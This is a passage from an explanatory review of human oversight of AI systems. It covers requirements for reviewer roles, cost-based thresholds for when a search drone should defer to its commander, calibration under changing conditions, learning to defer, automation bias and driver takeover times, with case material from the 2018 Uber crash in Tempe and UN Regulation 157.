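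The assistant works through the contract without interruption, and the lawyers can see little of its reasoning, so its pattern is autonomous generation. Contracts are also highly sensitive. The paralegal is a reviewer, and her gap is that she must approve suggestions even though she cannot trace the evidence for them. The senior lawyer is a coordinator, and his gap is that he knows about the process but has no formal way to take charge of it.

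From these gaps, Mao and colleagues derive a goal, the obstacles to it and finally four requirements, here slightly shortened:

- The assistant shall display sources, confidence indicators and a short summary of its reasoning for each suggested change.
- The paralegal shall verify that adequate evidence supports each change before approving it.
- The assistant shall keep detailed logs of its reasoning steps and sources.
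- The senior lawyer shall periodically audit the logs.

The method's main strength is that it links the first two. It gives the paralegal a duty and the assistant the task of supplying what she needs to fulfil it. In the terms of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, her ability rises to match her authority. A requirement that "the paralegal shall check all changes" would have given her the duty without the information to fulfil it, like the drone commander with her blurred picture.

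But the requirements are hard to check. Two lawyers could disagree about whether evidence is "adequate", and "periodic" would allow audits ten years apart. A testable version might require the paralegal to open each cited source before approving a change, and the senior lawyer to examine 50 approved changes every month.

The four requirements also don't resolve the senior lawyer's gap, where several people shared responsibility and nobody was clearly accountable for the outcome. He now has an audit to perform, but none of the requirements specifies whether he or the paralegal must answer to a client for a bad clause.

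The paralegal doesn't fit her entry in the table either. The entry describes a reviewer who lacks the authority to change the results, but she can modify every suggestion and lacks only the evidence. Mao and colleagues describe her gap correctly in their analysis, but an analyst who relied on the table would have given her more authority instead of evidence.

The ratings also don't distinguish between a human who acts as a gate and one who acts as a switch. The answer to "How often can humans intervene?" could be "rarely" both for an assistant whose changes wait for approval (a gate) and for one whose changes go into the contract unless somebody objects (a switch). An analyst therefore has to apply Baum and Laux's test separately.

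### The study

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 participants, of whom 17 were computer science students and three were software engineers. Each wrote requirements for two medical documentation systems, one that helps to plan treatments and one that summarises follow-up visits. For one system they used ordinary goal-oriented requirements engineering, and for the other they first analysed patterns, roles and gaps. Two experts, who did not know which method each participant had used, then rated the results from 1 to 5:

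| Quality | Ordinary method | With gap analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 | +0.04 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 | +0.79 |
| Process traceability | 3.79 | 3.71 | −0.08 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 | +0.21 |
| Representational traceability | 3.67 | 4.46 | +0.79 |
| Conformance | 4.21 | 4.58 | +0.38 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 | +0.17 |

(Mao and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.) Representational traceability means the document links each requirement to the role and gap it came from. Process traceability means a reader can follow the reasoning from step to step. Conformance means the document follows the intended format.

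The gap analysis made the documents more consistent and better linked, but hardly more complete. This matters because a document that leaves a decision unassigned is incomplete. The method seems to help analysts organise the concerns they have already thought of, but not to help them think of many more.

The participants' ratings differed from the experts'. On a scale where 3 meant no preference, participants gave the new method an average of 4.33 for completeness and 4.08 for process traceability, where the experts saw a slight decline. The experts' ratings are the stronger evidence, because the participants had to agree or disagree that the new method was "better", and people tend to agree with statements worded that way.

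Even those results need caution. Mao and colleagues swapped the two medical systems between groups, but according to their description, everyone used the ordinary method first and the gap analysis second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. They also report no statistical test of the expert ratings and have not tried the method in an industrial project. Participants needed about 31 minutes with the gap analysis and 29 without it.

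### One decision, four methods

In step 9 of the river search, the commander's recall of the other drones ends the search too early if she confirmed a log or if a second person is in the water. The four methods would probably treat this decision as follows:

| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probing questions | The recall is a human command, and a confirmed sighting triggers it | That the confirmation could be wrong, since the questions about overriding concern only the drones' decisions |
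| Extended control loop | The commander may be overloaded or have an outdated screen when she confirms | The second victim, unless a drone reports another sighting |
| Hazard analysis | The drones leave while someone is still in the water | Nothing in principle, but only if an analyst thinks of this outcome |
| Gap analysis | The commander approves an opaque result without enough information | The second victim, because that mistake has nothing to do with her authority or the model's transparency |

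Treating commands as requests, as Nelson and colleagues do, would not prevent the mistake either, because their drones check whether a movement is safe to fly, and the flight home is safe.

Hazard analysis is the method most likely to identify the possibility of a second victim, because it starts with the person in the water instead of the people and machines around them. It could lead to a requirement that at least one drone continues the search until the boat crew reports that everyone is accounted for. But an analyst has to list the decisions before asking how each could end in an accident, and the probing questions are better suited to producing that list. The gap analysis can then show whether the person named for each decision has the information and authority to make it. Only Mao and colleagues compared their method with an alternative, and nobody in these studies combined the methods.

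## When low confidence should send a decision to a human

After analysts identify a decision and the person who should take it, they still need to specify when the AI system should hand it over. In the most common fallback, the system does so when its confidence score is low. Designers can find the threshold by trial and error or calculate it from the loss each mistake would cause.

### Calculating the threshold from costs

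The calculation goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 worked out when a character-recognition machine should reject a character instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for a rejection, the machine should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, "no" when it is below *c*, and reject everything in between. With *c* = 0.2, the machine decides alone when that probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2.

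Chow's rule is symmetrical because both mistakes cost the same. In a river search, following a log wastes some flying time, while ignoring a victim may cost a life. Suppose that a false alarm costs 10, a missed victim costs 1,000, and asking the commander costs 2, because it takes her time and delays the drone. Suppose also that she always answers correctly. If *p* is the probability that the picture shows a victim, the drone has three options:

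| Option | Cost if it is a log | Cost if it is a victim | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track without asking | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − *p*) |
| Ignore | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000*p* |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The drone should track anything with *p* above 0.8 without asking, because the expected loss from tracking, 10(1 − *p*), is then less than the loss of 2 from asking. It should ignore anything with *p* below 0.002, because the expected loss from ignoring, 1,000*p*, is then less than 2. Between those thresholds, it should ask.

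The harm of missing a victim doesn't affect the upper threshold, which sets how sure the drone must be before it acts alone, because the victim is safe whether the drone tracks or asks. It only affects how readily the drone may *ignore* something.

Without a commander to ask, the drone should track whenever 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1,000*p*, which means whenever *p* is above about 0.01. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) uses the same rule for cars, keeping a detection if its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss (100 in the drone's case). A perfect commander raises the threshold for tracking from 0.01 to 0.8. Over most of that range her answers save flying time, since a drone on its own would have tracked the victims anyway.

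The threshold a designer chooses implies a belief about costs. An example from the DroneResponse project uses a threshold of 0.4, which is right only if 1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of a false alarm) = 0.4. Asking a perfect commander would then have to cost 0.6 times as much as a false alarm, or 6 instead of 2. That could be true when she is busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that limited human capacity makes the cost of asking change with the workload. But if a designer thinks asking the commander costs much less than a wasted flight, this calculation doesn't support a threshold of 0.4.

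### A commander who makes mistakes

Real commanders sometimes answer wrongly. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for this by adding two parts: a fixed cost for consulting the human and a further cost whenever the human is wrong. Suppose the commander never mistakes a log for a victim but wrongly rejects a share *m* of the real victims. Asking then costs 2 + 1,000*mp* on average, and the drone should track alone when

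*p* > 8 / (10 + 1,000*m*)

| Share of real victims the commander rejects | Drone should track alone above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.07 |

If the commander mistakenly rejects just one victim in a hundred, the upper threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4. At a confidence of 0.4, asking her carries a penalty of 2 for the interruption and an average of 4 for her possible mistake. The total of 6 equals the expected penalty from a 0.6 chance of a false alarm. The lower threshold hardly changes.

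Mistakes in the other direction matter much less. If the commander recognises every victim but confirms one log in ten as a victim, the upper threshold only falls from 0.8 to about 0.78. An engineer setting the threshold therefore needs to know which mistakes the commander makes, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

The table assumes that a drone saves the victim if it starts tracking on its own. But in the river search, the commander checks the sighting after tracking has started. If she would reject the same victim then, her mistake does as much harm as if she had checked before tracking began, and the threshold returns to 0.8. Tracking first helps only if the extra pictures make her less likely to be wrong.

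In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) paid online workers to find the person in nearly 5,000 drone pictures taken from 10 to 90 metres away. The workers did worse as the distance grew and as more of the person was hidden. At 30 metres, they needed about 18 seconds per picture, while a vision model takes less than a tenth of a second. The workers knew that every picture contained a person, so the results don't show how often people wrongly confirm a log as a person. A commander who receives an alert also has an easier task than the workers did, because she knows where to look.

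### Confidence and reliability

The calculation so far treats the score as the true probability that the picture shows a victim. But a model trained on summer pictures may give meaningless scores in snow, and no one can tell this from the score alone.

Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, want the drone to take into account both the confidence and the reliability of its model. Confidence is the probability that the model is right, given the evidence it uses. Reliability is whether the model can do its job at all in the present conditions. They propose two ways to detect a loss of reliability during flight.

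One technique is uncertainty estimation. The software accounts for known camera noise, for example from glare or vibration, and runs the model several times on the same picture, each time with a random part of the network switched off. If the scores stay between 0.40 and 0.46, the answer is stable. If they jump between 0.1 and 0.8, the answer depends on chance details of the model's training, and the drone should not rely on it.

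Such an estimate changes from frame to frame, and a drone that reacted to every change would keep gaining and losing its permission to track. Abraham and colleagues prevent this with a hysteresis band, a gap between two thresholds. For instance, the drone might treat the model as unreliable once the uncertainty rises above 0.6, and as reliable again only when it falls below 0.5.

The other way is to look for *covariate shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it works in now. The covariates are measurable features of a picture, such as light, weather, terrain or camera angle. Engineers label the training pictures with these features and estimate how well the model performs for each combination. During the flight, other programs label the live video in the same way, and the software looks up the expected performance. If it is snowing and hardly any training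 pictures contain snow, there is reason to doubt the model's output even when the score is high and stable.

The software sets a flag called "loss of reliability" to true if the uncertainty is too high or if the training data covers the current conditions too poorly. Three requirements, here slightly reworded, use this flag together with the score:

> **AR1:** When the vision model's score for a candidate victim is at or above the detection threshold and the model is reliable, the drone switches to tracking and notifies the commander.

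> **AR2:** When the score is at or above the detection threshold and the model is unreliable, the drone temporarily lowers its autonomy level and sends a high-priority alert requesting permission to track.

> **AR3:** When the score is between the alert threshold and the detection threshold, the drone sends a low-priority alert and continues its current task.

In their example, the detection threshold is 0.4 and the model gives a candidate victim a score of 0.43. On a clear day, the drone would start tracking. But it is snowing, and the training pictures include too little snow, so AR2 applies and the drone asks the commander, who can confirm the sighting, reject it or request more pictures. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is now a gate, whereas on a clear day she would be a switch.

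Abraham and colleagues proposed this system but did not test it. They had built a weather classifier and used another program to label the river and people in video from the South Bend Fire Department. They left the integration into DroneResponse and all experiments with thresholds to later work, so their paper doesn't show whether the system would raise the flag at the right times.

### What the three requirements leave out

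An engineer can check a set of rules for completeness by listing every combination of conditions and looking for the rule that applies to each:

| Score | Model reliable | Model unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the detection threshold | AR1: track and notify | AR2: request permission |
| Between the two thresholds | AR3: low-priority alert | AR3: low-priority alert |
| At or below the alert threshold | No rule | No rule |

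In the middle row, the drone does the same thing whether or not the model is reliable. This makes sense on a clear day, when a score of 0.3 is a reason to think the object is probably not a victim. In snow, the same score is weak evidence either way, yet the alert still gets a low priority. DroneResponse may hide low-priority alerts when the screen is full.

AR3 is also ambiguous. In the original wording, the drone continues with its current "tracking task", but a drone that has just seen a possible victim is normally still searching. Programmers might therefore make it either keep searching or follow the possible victim.

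The bottom row has the most serious gap. The system alerts nobody to a victim whose score is at or below the alert threshold, even when the software has already established that the model is unreliable. The flag adds caution only for high scores, but low scores are the more likely problem in bad weather. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared vision models on matching artificial scenes with and without bad weather. In snow and fog, the models missed many more objects, while the share of false detections barely changed. The objects were flying drones, but a model could miss people in a river in the same way.

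Search-and-rescue models have shown an extreme version of this. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three types of model on two collections of aerial search pictures, using thresholds set in clear conditions and then left unchanged, as a rescue service would leave them. The models found between 75% and 89% of the people in clear pictures, but all three found nobody when the pictures were darkened to about the level of a dim dusk. On 300 real night pictures from a different collection, one of the models found 2 of 759 people, although the change from countryside to city streets may explain part of that failure.

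Lowering the alert threshold would not have helped in the darkened pictures. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also calculated a measure that covers all possible thresholds, and it too was close to zero, so the models had mostly stopped detecting the people rather than just giving them low scores. When the screen shows no alerts, a commander therefore can't tell whether the river is empty or the drone is unable to search it.

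The missing requirement therefore can't depend on a detection. It could use the pattern for a state that lasts:

> While the vision model is unreliable, the drone shall mark the stretch of river it films as not searched and inform the drone commander.

She could then send a drone with a thermal camera or a crew with torches. Vinaykumar and Kamasani similarly recommend telling operators in which conditions the model fails, detecting those conditions during the flight, and not using the model as the main search method in them. Darkness is easy to detect because a drone can measure the light directly. Additional training is less certain to help. After training on mildly darkened pictures, the models found 6% to 19% of the people in the darkest ones, but the model they tried on the real night pictures found only 4 of the 759 people.

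In another design, from *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), a drone with a medium score scans the area around the object again and sends the human a temporary alert in case she has time to look. If the new pictures raise the score above the upper threshold, the drone sends a full alert and waits for her answer. Otherwise it takes no further action. Rescanning is a fourth option that the cost calculation left out, and it often takes fewer resources than asking the human. But this design also has a lower threshold, below which the drone does nothing.

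The costs in the example suggest that designers tend to set such lower thresholds too high. If the alert threshold were 0.2 and the scores were correct probabilities, ignoring an object with a score of 0.15 would cost 150 on average, compared with 2 for asking about it. But a drone that asked about everything above 0.002 would soon overwhelm the commander, and each further question would then cost much more than 2.

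### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores agree with how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of vision models in unfamiliar conditions, gives the example of a score of 0.8 that turns out to be correct about 80% of the time. For the drone, calibration means that for every score *s*,

P(victim | score = *s*) = *s*

Engineers usually measure the disagreement with the *expected calibration error*. They sort the model's detections into groups with similar scores, compare the average score in each group with the share of correct detections, and average the differences:

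ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of detections in group *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose 100 detections have an average score of 0.85, but only 60 of them show a person. Another 100 have an average score of 0.3, and 30 show a person. The difference is 0.25 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the error is 0.125.

The drone would track all 100 objects in the first group without asking, because 0.85 is above 0.8. If the score were right, tracking would lead to an average loss of 1.5 per object, less than the loss of 2 from asking. The actual average is 4, so the drone should have asked. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the same weakness in Chow's rule, which performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

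The scores only have to be accurate enough to show which side of a threshold the true probability is on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes, if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. This makes the upper threshold fairly easy to check, since a few hundred labelled pictures with scores around 0.8 would be enough to reveal a large error. Around 0.002, only one picture in 500 shows a victim, so a team would need to label thousands of pictures to find even a handful that do.

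### Why one threshold does not fit all conditions

Researchers noticed the problem with fixed thresholds when they began to let robots ask for help. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe a learner that drives a simulated car and asks a human teacher what to do when its confidence is low. They found three ways in which a single threshold goes wrong:

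- It can be too strict. In one illustration, the learner could classify every case correctly but still asked about 28% of them.
- It can be too lenient, so that the learner acts alone where two kinds of case overlap and it cannot tell them apart.
- It can suit one kind of case and not another. In their illustration, a threshold that worked well for one class marked 42% of the other as uncertain.

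They solved this by calculating a separate threshold for each boundary between classes, equal to the average confidence of the learner's past mistakes there. With the best single threshold they could find by hand, the car needed 1,008 demonstrations from the teacher and spent 3.8% of the time in collisions. Separate thresholds halved both figures, to 504 demonstrations and 1.9% of the time.

They also added a distance test, which triggers a request for help whenever the situation is too far from every training example. The test doesn't use confidence, because a classifier can be highly confident in a region where it has no examples. Abraham and colleagues' check for covariate shift serves the same purpose.

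Neither test catches a mistake that the learner makes confidently in a familiar situation. To catch these, Chernova and Veloso had the teacher watch the car and correct it. When the teacher only corrected mistakes, the car avoided all collisions after 547 demonstrations. This was one simulated task, but it illustrates why a low-confidence fallback can't replace a supervisor who can also step in unasked.

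Recent vision models still have this problem. Taylor and colleagues tried to keep the share of missed objects in photographs of road traffic below 20%. A single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog, and a threshold from clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. They then calculated a threshold for each condition, choosing the highest one that kept misses on a set of labelled pictures within the limit. This brought misses under 20% in every condition, but at night it caused 43 to 117 false alarms per picture, more than any commander could answer if each became a question.

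Separate thresholds also require the software to identify the conditions. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera alone but could not reliably identify fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed. Abraham and colleagues' weather classifier would need to identify fog reliably for their flag to work.

The number of false alarms depends on location as well as weather. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) used mountain search pictures from one location to set a model's threshold so that it would produce a fixed number of false alarms per picture. At new locations, the model produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. A fire department that adjusts the threshold on its training ground could therefore get two or three times as many false alarms as expected on the river.

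Venkat and Anjali also tested consulting a second model before a human. The drone sent its 16 most promising picture sections to a larger model on the ground, which rescored them. The share of people found rose from 45% to 54%. The number of false alarms may also have fallen, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. A requirement for handling low confidence can therefore include a second model's check before the system asks the commander.

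### Calibration when conditions change

If confidence scores become unreliable in new conditions, engineers can try to correct them. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which lowers or raises all the scores. Engineers choose the number using labelled pictures, and the correction works only if these resemble the pictures the model will process later.

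Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, show how badly this can fail. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. One network's calibration error was 61.9%, and temperature scaling only reduced it to 61.3%. A new method, which used photographs of house numbers but not the correct answers, reduced it to 21.5%. Calibrating the network with the correct answers reduced it to about 1%.

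This is a reason for a rescue service to collect and label pictures taken in snow, fog and darkness before relying on any method that doesn't use them. An error of 21.5% is much better than 61.9%, but it is still too large for a rule that depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.8.

Dong and colleagues also prove that covariate shift does not always spoil calibration. In their definition of covariate shift, the mix of pictures changes, but the probability that a given picture shows a victim stays the same. The scores remain as well calibrated as before exactly when, for every score, the pictures that receive it show a victim equally often on average under the old and new conditions. For example, if clear and snowy pictures with a score of 0.8 both show a victim 80% of the time, the threshold is still right, however different the pictures look.

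Some models seem to come close to this. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that the calibration error of one detector, Faster R-CNN, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, while that of YOLO detectors stayed low in all weather. If a YOLO detector's training data contained no rain, Abraham and colleagues' flag would still go up in rain, and the commander would get questions that the drone could have answered itself. The flag warns that scores may be unreliable but does not measure how wrong they are.

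A low calibration error doesn't mean that the model finds people, either. The measure compares scores with detections, so it leaves out people the model misses. One of the models that found nobody in the darkened search pictures also belonged to the YOLO family.

For a fallback to work, the drone has to give its mistakes lower scores than its correct answers, so that it keeps the easy pictures and passes the hard ones to a human. Probabilities that are correct on average don't guarantee this. Researchers call this task *selective prediction*. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested it on several kinds of shift, including tissue images from a hospital not represented in the training data. As the shift grew, low confidence became a worse guide to which cases were hard, and the models were wrong with high confidence. Temperature scaling improved calibration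 but not the selection, because it changes all the scores in much the same way and largely preserves their order. Methods that changed the order, such as averaging the answers of several models, improved the selection.

### Learning when to ask

A fixed threshold takes no account of whether the human would do any better on the same picture. In *learning to defer*, engineers train the system to predict this as well. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), an influential paper by Mozannar and Sontag, starts from the principle that the model should hand over a case only if its own expected error is higher than the human's. If all mistakes cost the same and questions are free, the system should defer when

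P(human is right | picture) ≥ P(model is right | picture)

Suppose the drone refers a picture to the commander whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. It would refer a blurred picture with a confidence of 70%, but this makes the result worse if the commander judges only 60% of such pictures correctly. For a sharp picture with an unusual wetsuit, the model's confidence might be 85% and the commander might be right 99% of the time. The fixed threshold would let the drone decide, while learning to defer would send the picture to the commander.

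To apply this rule, the system needs records of how the human performed on many similar pictures, but that performance can change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper presents a system that learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session and defers to that person less often when it predicts they will do badly.

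In tests with everyday pictures and simulated people, this system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. The simulated people's accuracy followed that of three real people over time. When Mou and colleagues replayed the real people's answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. They have not tried the system with people at work.

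The system can only measure how well a person is doing from the cases it hands over, so if it estimates that the commander is tired and stops sending her cases, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case to check. In a river search, even this feedback may be missing, because nobody knows whether she was right until the boat arrives, and no boat goes if she rejects a sighting. Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that sends a tired person fewer cases reduces human oversight, so the person should remain able to overrule it.

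The rule for choosing which cases to send to a human can change how well the human judges them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that several deferral methods hand over rare cases far more often than common ones. In one collection of chest X-rays, 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed on 10% of all images, they passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

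They then asked 226 people to each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind, whether it was smooth or not. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a more even mix and begin to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up. A commander who receives one log after another might therefore start confirming some of them. Earlier experiments with airport security screening found instead that people overlook rare dangerous objects among many harmless ones. With the costs above, overlooking a dangerous object would be a hundred times worse than confirming a log.

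Either way, engineers can't treat the share of victims that the commander wrongly rejects as a constant in the formula. A new threshold changes the mix of pictures she sees, which may change her error rate, which in turn changes the best threshold. The engineers therefore have to measure her accuracy on the pictures that the rule would send her, not just on a random sample, and measure it again after they change the rule.

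A system can also learn whom to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulated three experts who each knew different kinds of object, and its method learned to send pictures to the experts more likely to recognise them. In the river search, a question about a wetsuit might go to a rescue diver instead of the drone commander.

All these methods still hand over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which this is a waste. The human and the machine each know something that the other does not, and each is right half the time. However the system divides the cases between them, it is right half the time too. A model that combines the human's knowledge with its own does better. For a doubtful sighting near the bridge, the drone could therefore ask for the fact it lacks:

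> When the vision model's score for a detected person is between the two thresholds, the drone shall ask the drone commander whether any rescuers are in the water at that position.

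## Whether the human can take the decision in time

A question about rescuers in the water only helps if the drone commander answers while the drone can still see the person. A handover runs from the system's request to the human's effective decision, and it takes time at every stage. The commander may still be dealing with an earlier alert. She then has to notice the new one, understand the situation and decide, and the drone has to carry out her decision. All of this has to fit into the time available:

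waiting + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ time available

Suppose the current will carry a victim out of the camera's view in 40 seconds. If the commander needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to understand it and 5 to decide, and the drone needs 2 to respond, she must turn to the alert within 18 seconds of the drone sending it. The assumption that "the commander answers within 20 seconds" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the 20 seconds start when the drone sends the alert or when she turns to it.

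### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can make the work left to people harder. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, yet rely on them when the automation fails.

A person who takes over usually faces an abnormal situation, which demands more skill than routine work. But people lose skills they don't practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) may have measured such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared examinations that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients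 may explain part of the decline.

People who control a process themselves also know what it has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of industrial plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which nobody can do in an emergency. Researchers call this knowledge situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A commander who turns to an alert may immediately see a dark shape in the water, but she needs longer to work out that the drone is near the bridge where firefighters are wading, and longer still to predict where the current will take the shape.

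Constant watching would preserve this awareness, but Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their supervisors get the least practice.

A person who looks in time may still accept whatever the machine suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. An alert that shows the commander a picture labelled "person" also suggests an answer, even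 though the drone sends the alert because its classification is uncertain.

### How long people take to resume control

Most measurements of handovers come from driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control on a motorway when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and their times were longer and varied more when they had been reading a newspaper. A time limit based on the median driver is too short for half of drivers, so a requirement should base the limit on the slow end of the range.

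*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when the request came with sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer.

A driver who has touched the wheel may not yet have regained full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. If a requirement measures only the first response, a handover would count as complete while the driver was still working out what to do.

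These times don't apply directly to a drone commander, who judges a picture instead of steering. But her times probably vary too, and a fire department can measure them in exercises before it sets a time limit in a requirement.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

In the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the design left almost no time for the handover. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera that filmed the safety driver, who was the supervisor. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road in the dark.

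| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
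| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane, plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency, holds back the brakes | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which switches the software off |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h | |

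The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept treating the pedestrian as a new object and could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had also programmed the software to hold back the brakes for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software gave no alert when this second began. Afterwards, it would have braked fully, within its limits, if that could still have prevented the crash. Otherwise it was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as quoted by KQED, "The system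 is not designed to alert the operator." The more precise final report records an alarm, but it came when the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

The same trip provides a rough measure of how long the safety driver needed. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had alerted her that it was switching itself off, and she took over 3 seconds later. At a speed *v* of about 20 metres per second and with the software's maximum braking *a* of 7 m/s², an alert would have to come at least this long before impact for the car to stop:

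takeover time + *v* / 2*a* = 3 + 20 / 14 ≈ 4.4 seconds

At that moment, the software had detected the pedestrian but classified her as an unknown object outside the car's path. To alert the driver in time, it would have had to treat such objects as possible dangers, which would have produced many false alarms. Uber avoided these alarms by relying on the driver to recognise emergencies without help.

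Uber's software had switched off the car's built-in safety systems. In a simulation by Volvo, those systems would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo and Uber said that Volvo's systems could not run alongside Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority.

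In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB names the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. It also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes.

Uber expected the driver to keep watching, with her hands hovering over the wheel. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. A camera recorded her, but Uber rarely checked such recordings, and it had stopped sending a second person in each car. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber could have foreseen that its assumption would fail. After the crash,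 Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

### What vehicle rules demand

International rules for production cars take a different approach. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The text that UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, issued with the amendments of January 2023 sets out the handover in stages:

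| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Before any request | Check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement from the last 30 seconds |
| Start of the request | Show a visual signal with sound or vibration, suspend any entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the request, with vibration if the car is moving |
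| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, begin to slow to a stop with the hazard lights on |

The car may begin the stop at once if a fault is severe. A driver can respond by taking hold of the wheel, but the car must confirm that they are attentive, for example that they are looking at the road, before it switches the system off.

For events the car can predict, the request must come early enough for the car to stop by itself if the driver never responds. Suppose the system can't continue past a certain point and the car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second. In 10 seconds it covers 361 metres. Slowing down at 4 m/s², the normal limit in the regulation, takes another 163 metres. The car must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres before that point, about 19 seconds before it comes to a stop.

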